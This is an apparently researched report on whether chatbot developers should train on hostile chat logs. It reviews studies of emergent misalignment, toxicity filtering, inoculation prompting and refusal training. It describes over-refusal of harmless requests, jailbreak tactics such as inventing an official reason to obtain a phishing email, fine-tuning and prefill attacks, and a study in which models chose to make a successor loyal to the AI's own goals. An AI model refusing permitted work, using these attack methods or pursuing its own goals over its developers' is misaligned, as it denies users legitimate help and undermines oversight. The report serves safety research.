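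The number and choice of bad examples also matter. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Training on only a random 5% of them, or about 295 examples, produced a similar rate.

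They then estimated how much each example contributed to the misalignment. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference. So even when every example is bad, a classifier's harmfulness ratings don't necessarily identify the examples that contribute most to misalignment.

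The filter in the earlier worked example left harmful conversations at 0.1% of the data, well below any share in the table. These experiments don't show whether such a small share is safe, but they are a reason to test the finished model with prompts that resemble the conversations the filter was supposed to remove.

### Hidden or removed

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. A similarly short round of training on correct health advice, a different subject, left 0.5% misaligned. These results seem at first to refute the claim that later training only hides bad behaviour.

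Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question whether recovery is so easy. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and at first it recovered after as few as 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. The model may have been picking up the style of the safe answers as much as their content. They also found that misalignment was sensitive to such superficial features, which is a reason for caution about evidence of harm as well as evidence of recovery.

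Dubiński and colleagues tried a much longer repair. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chats. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When told to format its answers as code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as on ordinary questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The repair therefore left some of the behaviour in place, but a rate that low, in an unusual format, is a much smaller problem than the one the researchers started with.

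Another way to test the premise is to see whether harmless training brings back behaviour that safety training had suppressed. A 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, which Betley and colleagues cite, reported that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the user doesn't intend it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* similarly found that training on Dolci and Tulu 3, two public collections of preference data, improved models' general performance but made them less robust to certain harmful requests. The people who assembled Dolci's roughly 260,000 pairs of answers were trying to build the best model they could, but some of the pairs may favour harmful answers, so this isn't a pure test of harmless data.

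Wang and colleagues found that harmless data can also make an existing fault worse. An internal version of GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide unprompted, and fine-tuning it on benign human-written text made this more common. However, this version had no safety training to suppress the behaviour before the fine-tuning.

Rao and colleagues review two explanations for why safety training can be fragile. One is that it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that starts without the usual refusal may go on to comply. The other is that models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered pretraining data, reports that users can fine-tune refusals away but find it harder to teach a model knowledge it never acquired.

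All this makes prevention look better than repair. But if Wang and colleagues are right, the model learns its toxic persona in pretraining, from the many villains in novels, forums and news reports. Excluding hostile chats would then at most avoid strengthening that persona.

### Raw logs, corrected logs and classifiers

The case for excluding unedited logs is strong when the assistant complied with a harmful request or answered an insult with another. The developer would be training the model on the behaviour it wants to prevent, and couldn't rely on later training to remove it completely. Such training might also cause broad misalignment, but that is less certain, and the case for exclusion is strong without it. When the assistant refused properly or stayed calm, the log contains no bad answer to copy, so this argument is no reason to exclude it if the developer masks the user's words.

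Models tend to copy their training data, which is a reason to keep a conversation once its bad answer has been corrected. Epifano compared correction with deletion on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of harmless chats. He selected a quarter of the bad examples at random, then either deleted them or had another model write a correct answer to each question. Deletion lowered the share of misaligned answers from 28.5% to 26.8%, a change too small to distinguish reliably from chance, while correction lowered it to 19.5%. When he deleted or corrected half of the bad examples, the share was 26.3% after deletion and 14.1% after correction. Rewording the bad advice without correcting it brought no clear benefit.

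Correction also worked better than deletion with a different model and with bad financial advice. But in all these comparisons, at least half of the bad examples stayed in the data. A developer who could find and delete every bad answer might not need to correct any, since models trained only on good advice don't become misaligned in this way. Correction is most useful when the filter misses many bad examples, as real filters do.

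Cheruvu and colleagues tested that situation with toxic conversations. They replaced each reply their classifier flagged as toxic with a harmless one, fine-tuned the chatbot on the result, and then used direct preference optimisation to favour the new replies over the old. The method reduced toxicity even when the classifier had become up to 85% worse at finding one category of toxic examples.

Google DeepMind's experiment supports the same conclusion. On 734 prompts, either Gemini's answer or OLMo's mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the model's confusion about the year, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The evidence from preference data is more mixed. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 to its preference data, then tested both removing the pairs most responsible and swapping their labels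 so that the model learned to prefer the other answer. According to Epifano, swapping worked better than removal only when the researchers changed the largest number of pairs.

Epifano's results give some support to the view that developers could use cleaner data instead of correcting the original prompts, though the choice depends largely on what real attacks contribute to red-teaming and refusal training. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding correct answers to new medical questions lowered the rate to 23.1%, about half the improvement from correcting the original examples. When he repaired a model that was already misaligned, correct answers to new questions worked as well as corrections, lowering the rate to 2.5% and 2.4% respectively. A developer who can write good answers to harmless questions may therefore get much of the benefit without using the harmful conversations.

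The premises give no reason to exclude harmful conversations from the training of a separate safety classifier, since that training doesn't change the chatbot. A successful jailbreak is a useful example of what the classifier should block, even though it would be a bad example for the chatbot to follow. The classifier can still affect the chatbot indirectly if the developer uses its scores to select training data or reward answers. Its mistakes could then train the chatbot to refuse harmless requests or tolerate harmful ones.

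## What happens when toxic text is filtered out

If harmful text added nothing that cleaner text lacks, a model trained without it should be at least as safe as one trained with it. Several groups have tested this by training models that differ mainly in how much toxic or dangerous text their data contained. Most of them filtered web pages and forum posts, not chat logs, and their models had between 0.1 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots. Applying the results to chatbot conversations therefore requires an inference. That inference is most direct for a company that uses chats as plain text in pretraining, and weaker for one that fine-tunes only on the assistant's replies.

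### What a toxicity filter costs

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public datasets. For the toxicity experiments, they scored each document with Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, and removed those above a chosen threshold. Models trained on more strictly filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity, even after being fine-tuned to recognise it. Models trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents, recognised toxicity best.

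Filtering also affected subjects unrelated to toxicity. Question-answering scores fell by an average of 2.0% with a filter that removed 24% of the data, and by 2.7% with one that removed 39%. Longpre and colleagues note that training on less text may have lowered the scores, but that can't be the only cause, because removing the least toxic 8% of the data raised them by 1.7%. Toxic text is also often high in quality. For example, books were the most toxic part of one dataset and among the best written, and leaving them out reduced both toxic output and the models' ability to recognise toxicity.

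### Why a more toxic model was easier to detoxify

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided the problem of lost data by keeping the clean text fixed and adding toxic text to it. They pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice.

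They expected the toxic text to help because of how models represent concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Kenneth Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

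Here $v_i$ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of concept $i$. An entanglement of 0 means the concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it shares its direction with another concept. If concept $i$ is toxicity and a developer pushes the model's activity a distance $s$ away from it, concept $j$ also shifts by $s\,|v_i \cdot v_j|$, which can be as much as $s\,\mathcal{E}_i$. At an entanglement of 0.2, a push of 10 units moves other concepts by at most 2 units. At 0.8, the same push moves some other concept by 8 units, and the model may lose abilities unrelated to toxicity.

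The researchers first tried this in a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, where the geometry forces at least one feature to have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and their entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of them. If toxicity is rare in filtered web text, it should be highly entangled too.

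The evidence from Olmo-1B itself is less direct. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, one of the model's many small components. When 4chan posts made up 25% of the training data, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average, but more of the heads reached high accuracy, and those are the heads that matter for steering.

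Steering, or inference-time intervention, changes the model's activity as it generates text. Li and colleagues picked the 30 attention heads that best detected toxicity and shifted their activity in the non-toxic direction at different strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The table shows average toxicity, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts and two models, one trained without 4chan posts and one with 4chan posts as 10% of its training data.

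| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

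Without treatment, the model trained on the 4chan posts was more toxic than the one trained without them, but after any of the treatments it was less toxic. The difference was slight after supervised fine-tuning and large after preference optimisation.

The figures for strong steering overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering damaged its general ability to predict text more than it damaged the clean model's (loss rose to 3.23, against 2.88). Weak steering is a fairer comparison. It raised the 4chan model's loss only from 2.62 to 2.65, and still left it less toxic on both tests than the clean model under medium steering, which had a loss of 2.72.

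With strong steering, the 4chan model was also slightly more resistant to an automated search for jailbreaks. The attack succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. Without steering, the rates were about equal, at 82% for the 4chan model and 80% for the clean one. Steered models were least toxic when toxic text made up 10% of their training data, and toxicity rose again beyond that share. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

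### Rewriting, refusals and warning tags

Developers can change toxic text instead of removing it or training on it raw. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared filtering with several ways of changing harmful web text. They scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. All the models then had the same post-training, which included refusals of harmful requests.

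At that point every model refused almost all harmful requests, so the choice of pretraining data seemed to make no difference. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless school maths problems, and tested them again. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after maths training |
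|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0 plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe than not filtering. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it.

For the third row, a language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to keep the facts but explain the harm. One original was an online image gallery page showing a postcard of a lynching, with a caption and an invitation to comment. The model rewrote it as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The researchers turned documents with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. The moral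 education data presented the same lessons in the form of articles.

Only the change from the first row to the second tests filtering. The later gains came from new text based on the harmful documents, much of which demonstrated the exact behaviour that scored well on the test. None of the five models was trained on refusals written from scratch, so the experiment can't show whether the harmful originals were necessary. It does show that a developer who deletes the harmful documents without replacing them may do worse than one who keeps them.

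Another way to keep harmful text in the training data is to mark it with a harmfulness tag. Maini and colleagues inserted a special warning token at random points in unsafe documents, making up about 5% of their length, and never put it in safe ones. The model learned to predict the token wherever text was becoming harmful. When the model writes an answer, a search method called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations at each step, drops the half that the model predicts are most likely to be followed by the token, and keeps the most fluent of the rest.

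Adding the tag and SafeBeam to the other measures reduced attack success to 8.4%. When the researchers introduced the tag only in post-training, attack success was about 30% after the maths training. The method worked well only when the pretraining data included the harmful text with its label. Safety pretraining seems to make the model only slightly less helpful. In a test with 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, it did not make the model refuse more of them.

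*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to study timing. Its models switched from safe text only to the mixture with rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. Before post-training, the model that never switched was the least safe under ordinary text generation, and those that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest. With SafeBeam, the model that used the mixture from the start did best. This supports the earlier result about filtering, but it isn't independent confirmation, because all five researchers had also worked on *Safety Pretraining*.

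### Unsafe answers from safe data

Filtering can also fail because a model works out the harmful answer from harmless text. This is hard to show with web data because nobody knows everything the model has read. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore invented a small medical world of drugs and their effects, and trained 135-million-parameter models only on data about it.

Statements in this world name either the drug first or the effect first. "Drug B leads to heart failure" warns of a side effect, which a patient might need to know. "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" would help someone who wants to cause heart failure, and the researchers counted only statements like this one as harmful. They left in the side-effect warnings and the effect-first statements about harmless effects, such as "lower blood pressure can be produced by drug A".

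After post-training, all the models refused direct requests for harm. Jinhan Li and colleagues then tried two attacks: supplying the opening of the answer, which makes it harder for a model to start with a refusal, and fine-tuning the models on harmless data. The filtered model gave the harmful answer in 30.6% of cases under the first attack and 43.2% after the second. It had never trained on the harmful statements, but it had learned what drug B did and, from the harmless examples, how to identify a drug from its effect.

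A stricter filter removed every mention of a harmful effect, including warnings. Both attacks then almost always failed, but accuracy on safe questions dropped from 73.46% to 53.89%. When the researchers instead rewrote the harmful statements to describe the effect as dangerous, the attacks succeeded 43.0% and 62.0% of the time, more often than with plain filtering, probably because the rewritten statements still linked each drug to the harm it caused. A rewrite that condemns a lynching can avoid this problem because it need not include information that makes another one easier.

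Training the model to check itself worked best. Jinhan Li and colleagues divided the pretraining text into short segments and inserted a verdict after each, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. The text ended after an unsafe verdict, so the model learned to stop writing there. In the medical world, these regular safety reflections lowered the success rates of the two attacks to 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%.

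The researchers repeated the test on models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on educational web pages. After fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the model with reflections complied with 7% of harmful requests. The released model from *Safety Pretraining* complied with more than 75%, or more than 60% with SafeBeam. Both results assume that the provider controls the fine-tuning and can mix in a few of its own safety examples. Without that control, the rate for the model with reflections rose from 7% to 79.5%. The method would suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but not one that publishes the parameters.

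Filtering has the same limit in image generators. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained on no unsafe images still produced some, at a rate of 23.1% with real photographs, apparently by combining safe elements. Fine-tuning on entirely safe images raised the rate further.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The case for filtering is strongest when the goal is to keep a model from learning specific facts. For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and its partners pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on subjects close to biological weapons. One version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. Another version passed those documents to a classifier to separate the dangerous ones from ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing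 power used for training.

On multiple-choice questions about the removed subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44% and a filtered one scored 34%, where guessing would give 25%. In a harder version that didn't show the possible answers together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering barely reduced the models' general knowledge.

The effect of filtering was also hard to undo. After the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology papers on the removed subjects, the models still performed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text broke some of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

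However, when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it as well as any other model. A chatbot that can search the web could therefore find what its training data left out. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, reduced this problem, but no combination of techniques withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

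According to the researchers, filtering works for biology but not for abuse because dangerous knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents. A model can't guess the steps of a laboratory procedure from novels and news reports, so it won't know them if the relevant papers are missing. Abuse and compliance are ways of behaving, which the researchers call propensities. An insult needs only common words and some idea of what hurts people, both of which a model can pick up almost anywhere, and agreeing to a harmful request needs even less.

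EleutherAI tested this idea on two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on text filtered for toxicity and harm. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was much easier to jailbreak with a prompt containing several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This result fits the explanation, but the models were small, and EleutherAI warns against assuming that the result applies to larger ones.

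The results from the medical world are consistent with this. Models there learned harmful facts from filtered text because the ordinary filter had removed only one way of stating those facts. The stricter filter removed the facts themselves and stopped the attacks, but it also made the models worse at answering safe questions, because the same data had helped with those. Filtering out instructions for growing a pathogen should do less damage, since a model can answer most questions without them.

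Chat logs can contain both bad manners, such as an exchange of insults, and dangerous knowledge, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent produced by a jailbreak. Excluding the jailbreak from pretraining makes sense, but it can keep a model from learning the recipe only if the developer has also removed the recipe from the web pages, papers and books in the training data.

### Text about AI systems that misbehave

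A log of a chatbot conversation also records how an AI assistant behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether descriptions of AI behavior influence a model that later acts as an assistant. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters and gave each one thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals.

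The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. When the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines, the rate fell to 31%. Adding invented documents about AI systems that behave badly to the unfiltered text, as about 1% of the data, raised the rate from 45% to 51%. Adding the same amount of text about AI systems that behave well instead lowered it to 9%, even though the ordinary text about bad AI was still there.

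The good examples had been written for the same situations as the test questions, so some of the effect could have been recall. But the rate also dropped from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The documents about bad behaviour had no effect on those questions. Tice and colleagues point out that their good examples often show an AI considering the bad action and deciding against it, while a model trained on filtered text rarely sees examples of that choice.

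Post-training changed how the models ranked. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, and the ordinary model did so 34% of the time. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI now fell between the two. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the 4chan posts, that a behaviour is easier to train away when the model represents it clearly.

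If this carries over to conversations, logs of patient refusals could be useful pretraining text, while logs of successful jailbreaks would add more examples of an AI giving in. The evidence is limited, though, because the questions were multiple-choice and the models were too weak to act on their choices. The good examples also did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

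Inoculation prompting is a way to train on bad answers that a developer can't or doesn't want to remove. The developer leaves each answer unchanged but adds an instruction to its prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "write a very mean and disrespectful response". After training, users send ordinary prompts without the instruction. The idea is that the model learns to be mean when asked, which makes it less likely to become mean in general.

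One of the four tests in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to hostile chat logs than anything else in this literature. The researchers took posts and replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and kept the replies that were both persuasive and toxic. They then fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 24,000 of these exchanges, using the post as the user's message and the toxic reply as the assistant's.

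Four of the five added instructions made the finished model less abusive than one trained on the unchanged prompts and given a safety instruction only when tested. The replies also became slightly more persuasive. Blunt instructions worked better than mild ones, and an instruction to write something that would set off a moderation filter didn't work.

The method is sensitive to wording. In another test, on flattery, it became much less effective when Wichers and colleagues changed the instruction from "behave as if" the user's solution was correct to "respond as if" it was. The instruction also has to be safe to add to good answers, because a developer may not know which answers are bad. Adding it to clean data didn't significantly harm performance at the task, but adding it to the Reddit data made the model worse at following instructions.

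The method doesn't eliminate the bad behaviour, either. A second paper on it, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), fine-tuned models on insecure code with a prompt describing the assistant as malicious. The models behaved well by default, but became broadly misaligned when told that they were evil, and to some degree when told only that they write code. This is a serious weakness in a public chatbot, because any user can type such a sentence.

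If a chatbot insulted a user without being asked, inoculating the log is a possible alternative to deleting it, though correcting the answer would be safer. Inoculation is less useful for successful jailbreaks. The user has already asked for the harmful answer, so the unedited log is close to an inoculated example.

### Why the results differ

Whether filtering seems to help depends partly on when researchers measure safety. The clean version of Olmo-1B would have done better in a test straight after pretraining, but the version with 4chan posts did better after preference optimisation. In *Safety Pretraining*, the attack success rate straight after pretraining was 44% for the standard model and 11% for the model with safety measures. Post-training brought both rates close to zero, but the difference reappeared after the maths training. Developers who care about the finished chatbot should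 test that version, both under attack and after any further fine-tuning that customers can do.

The effect of toxic text also depends on the training stage. In pretraining, it can give the model a clearer representation of toxicity, which later training can use to suppress toxic output. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to reproduce the assistant's answers, and there may be no later stage to correct them. The 4chan experiment therefore doesn't support fine-tuning a chatbot on hostile replies. Several methods are meant to keep the benefit of toxic text without this risk: rewriting it, tagging it, adding reflections, or leaving toxic sentences in the context but out of the loss.

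Filtering fine-tuning data isn't enough by itself. *DataShield* (2026) ranked 10,000 ordinary instruction examples by how much they seemed likely to weaken a model's safety and removed the worst 20%. This made attacks less successful, but some models were still much less safe than before fine-tuning. Developers tend to combine methods. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer filtered sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text, then trained a separate version of the model for safety and had the final model learn from it.

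Chat logs would also contribute much less toxic text than these experiments used. If chats make up 5% of a company's pretraining data and 1% of their text is abusive, which is roughly the share of user messages that mistreated the assistant in LMSYS-Chat-1M, then abuse from chats is 0.05% of the data. In the mix that worked best for Olmo-1B, 4chan posts made up 10%. Web pages and books contain far more toxic text, so keeping or removing the abusive chats would probably have little effect on the model's ability to recognise toxicity or on how polite its responses are.

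The same reasoning doesn't apply to dangerous knowledge, because a model can learn it from a few documents. A developer who removed weapons research from the web data could reintroduce some of it by pretraining on successful jailbreaks of an older, unfiltered model.

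## Using real attacks for red-teaming and refusal training

The main argument for keeping hostile conversations is that a company needs them to make its chatbot safer. A model learns to handle attacks by training on examples of attacks paired with good answers, and a large user base will try things that the company's staff and attack-generating software miss. On this view, a company that deletes every jailbreak from its logs loses its best record of how people defeat its safeguards.

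Companies can use a record of real attacks for refusal training or for red-teaming, which means attacking their own system to find its failures. There is good evidence that training on attacks works. It is much less certain that the attacks have to come from real users, especially now that models have become so good at writing them.

### From a logged attack to a training pair

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an email that impersonates a bank and collects customers' passwords. The chatbot refuses. The user then invents an official-sounding reason, mentions her employer by name, and gets the email. A company could turn this conversation into a refusal example as follows:

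1. An automated filter flags the conversation, and a reviewer or a second model confirms that the request was harmful.
2. The company removes duplicates. If the user copied her invented reason from a forum, the logs may contain dozens of near-identical attempts.
3. Software replaces personal details, including the employer's name.
4. The company discards the email, because the chatbot should not have written it. The earlier refusal can stay.
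5. A person or a model writes a new answer. It declines to write the email, explains that it would help someone steal from the bank's customers, and offers to draft a notice about recognising such emails.
6. The company adds a harmless look-alike. This second example gives the same official-sounding reason but asks for the notice, and the answer provides it.
7. The model trains on both examples, with the loss masked on the user's words.
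8. The company tests the finished model on attacks from a later period and on harmless requests.

In the finished training pair, the prompt is the user's two messages with the first refusal between them, and the response is the new answer.

Collecting real attacks takes care because existing labels can be wrong. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,674 prompts that an earlier collection had labelled as jailbreaks and kept only about a third. They excluded many role-plays because they wanted only jailbreaks that work with any harmful request, but some of the other rejected prompts were harmless or weren't jailbreaks at all.

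The new answer matters just as much. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a study of safety training based on real attacks, started from a public fine-tuning set in which some answers began with a refusal and then complied. Because a model can't learn to refuse consistently from such examples, the researchers removed every refusal from the set.

Models can write the answers too. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI attached the relevant safety policy to each prompt, had a reasoning model write an answer that followed it, and used another model to discard unsafe answers. The training examples left the policy out, so GPT-5 had to learn to apply it without being shown it.

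Yuan and colleagues also moved away from training the model either to comply or to refuse. An older model, o3, gave a full answer to one version of a technical question about fireworks and refused another, although both asked for the same information. It had reacted to how suspicious the wording sounded. For GPT-5, the reward in reinforcement learning depended on the answer:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is the answer's safety and $h$ its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. An answer can count as helpful by offering a safe alternative. In the bank example, the fraudulent email might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.2. A refusal that offers the notice might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6. Of two models that differed only in their safety training,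 the one trained with this method gave safer answers to requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe answers to plainly malicious ones.

### What WildTeaming took from real logs

WildTeaming began with conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the user's message or the reply. The researchers gave each user message to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that produced a harmful answer. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics, or ways of disguising a request. GPT-4 then separated the underlying request in every prompt from its disguise and looked for further tactics, finding 5,688 distinct ones.

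The training set they built, WildJailbreak, contains none of the original conversations. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests. GPT-4 and another model, Mixtral, then turned them into 82,728 jailbreaks, each using two to seven randomly chosen tactics from real users. GPT-3.5 wrote refusals of the direct requests, and the researchers reused those refusals for the jailbreak versions. Models also wrote 50,050 direct requests that sound harmful but aren't and 78,706 harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks, along with helpful answers to all of them.

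To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 ordinary examples, with and without 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. They also tested parts of WildJailbreak separately. In the table, the first three columns of figures give the attack success rate, and the last gives how often the model refused harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks.

| Safety data added | Direct harmful requests | New WildJailbreak attacks | Jailbreaks from another collection | Harmless look-alikes refused |
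|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public safety data | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| All four parts of WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

Training on direct requests did little against jailbreaks, and a model trained on disguised requests still answered about a fifth of the direct ones. A model evidently needs examples of both. Safety training had little effect on general ability. The model scored slightly lower on one instruction-following test and higher on another.

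The older safety data included conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot. These data did not improve how the model handled direct requests, possibly because of the answers rather than the attacks. The researchers point out that such datasets were built for preference training, so even the preferred answer may be a poor one to imitate. WildJailbreak had both better answers and different attacks, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

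The amount of data also mattered. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples to a smaller training mix made the model noticeably safer, but it took up to 60,000, alongside 150,000 ordinary examples, to get satisfactory responses more than 95% of the time. The logged prompts alone would not have supplied that many, though a company with hundreds of millions of users would have far more of them.

WildJailbreak has since become part of Tulu 3, a widely used public post-training collection. Jinhan Li and colleagues used Tulu 3 for both their standard model and the one with safety reflections. Their results therefore show what reflections add to refusal training based partly on real attackers' tactics, and give no reason to think developers could skip that training.

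### Refusing too much

The most obvious drawback of training on attacks is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. The model trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful requests resisted almost every new attack of the same kind, but it refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes. The model trained on all four parts of the dataset refused 1.6% of them. The harmless examples also seem to have helped against unfamiliar attacks, since the success rate of jailbreaks from the other collection fell from 36.7% to 14.0%. The larger training set may explain some of that drop.

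A developer who selects a model on safety alone could easily choose the one that refuses too much. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) avoids this by selecting models on the harmonic mean of two scores:

$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The score $F = 2ab/(a+b)$ combines the share of attacks that a model resists, $a$, with the share of harmless requests that it answers, $b$. A model that refuses everything scores 0. On WildJailbreak's own test prompts, the model trained only on harmful requests has $a = 0.998$ and $b = 0.456$, so $F$ is about 0.63. The model trained on all four parts of the dataset scores about 0.98.

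Current models refuse far fewer harmless requests, but there is still a trade-off. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with and without its consumer app's standing instructions. The instructions raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 96.34% to 98.54%, but also raised refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects from 0.09% to 0.47%.

Labelling mistakes can add to the problem. When OpenAI investigated a low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content, it found that the cause was requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. A developer who turned those conversations into refusal examples would train the model to refuse legitimate translations. The students defending computer systems, whose requests older models often refused, would face a similar risk if a training set were full of real hacking requests and had no legitimate ones.

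### How laboratories use production conversations

OpenAI has good evidence that real conversations are useful for testing. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations representative of difficult cases from real use. OpenAI introduced the set because newer models were scoring almost perfectly on the older standard tests, which could no longer measure improvement. It built the set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well.

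Yuan and colleagues tested their new training method on about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, more than half of them about illegal activity, and graded four answers to each. Anthropic sampled real requests about computer security to check whether Opus 5's safeguards would block harmless defensive work.

These are all tests, and a company could run them on conversations it never trains on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card describes training against attacks with data from attacker models. The model's safety gains are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has to train on real users' attacks, though they support keeping those attacks for evaluation.

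Real and invented prompts also test different things. OpenAI tested its GPT-Live voice models with a synthetic set aimed at particular attacks on its policies and a separate set from production, and warned that results could differ because the two sets covered different risks. Invented prompts can cover a kind of misuse before anyone has tried it, while production prompts contain the ambiguous and half-finished requests that people actually send.

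### Paid attackers, competitions and generated attacks

A company that excluded its users' attacks would need another source of them, and the simplest is to pay people. Anthropic hires crowdworkers for adversarial testing and contracts specialist firms to attack its safeguards. For Opus 5, Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on a set of cyberattack tasks and completed one, using prompts tailored to that task. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. One success in about 116 hours is a slow way to collect examples, though it is a good sign for the safeguards, which include classifiers as well as the model's own training.

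Public competitions bring in more people, and *Adversarial Arena* (2026) proposes using them to crowdsource training data. Contestants agree to attack a model and know what the organisers will do with the results. But they also know which goals earn points, so their attacks may be poor evidence of what ordinary users want or how those users behave when a chatbot refuses.

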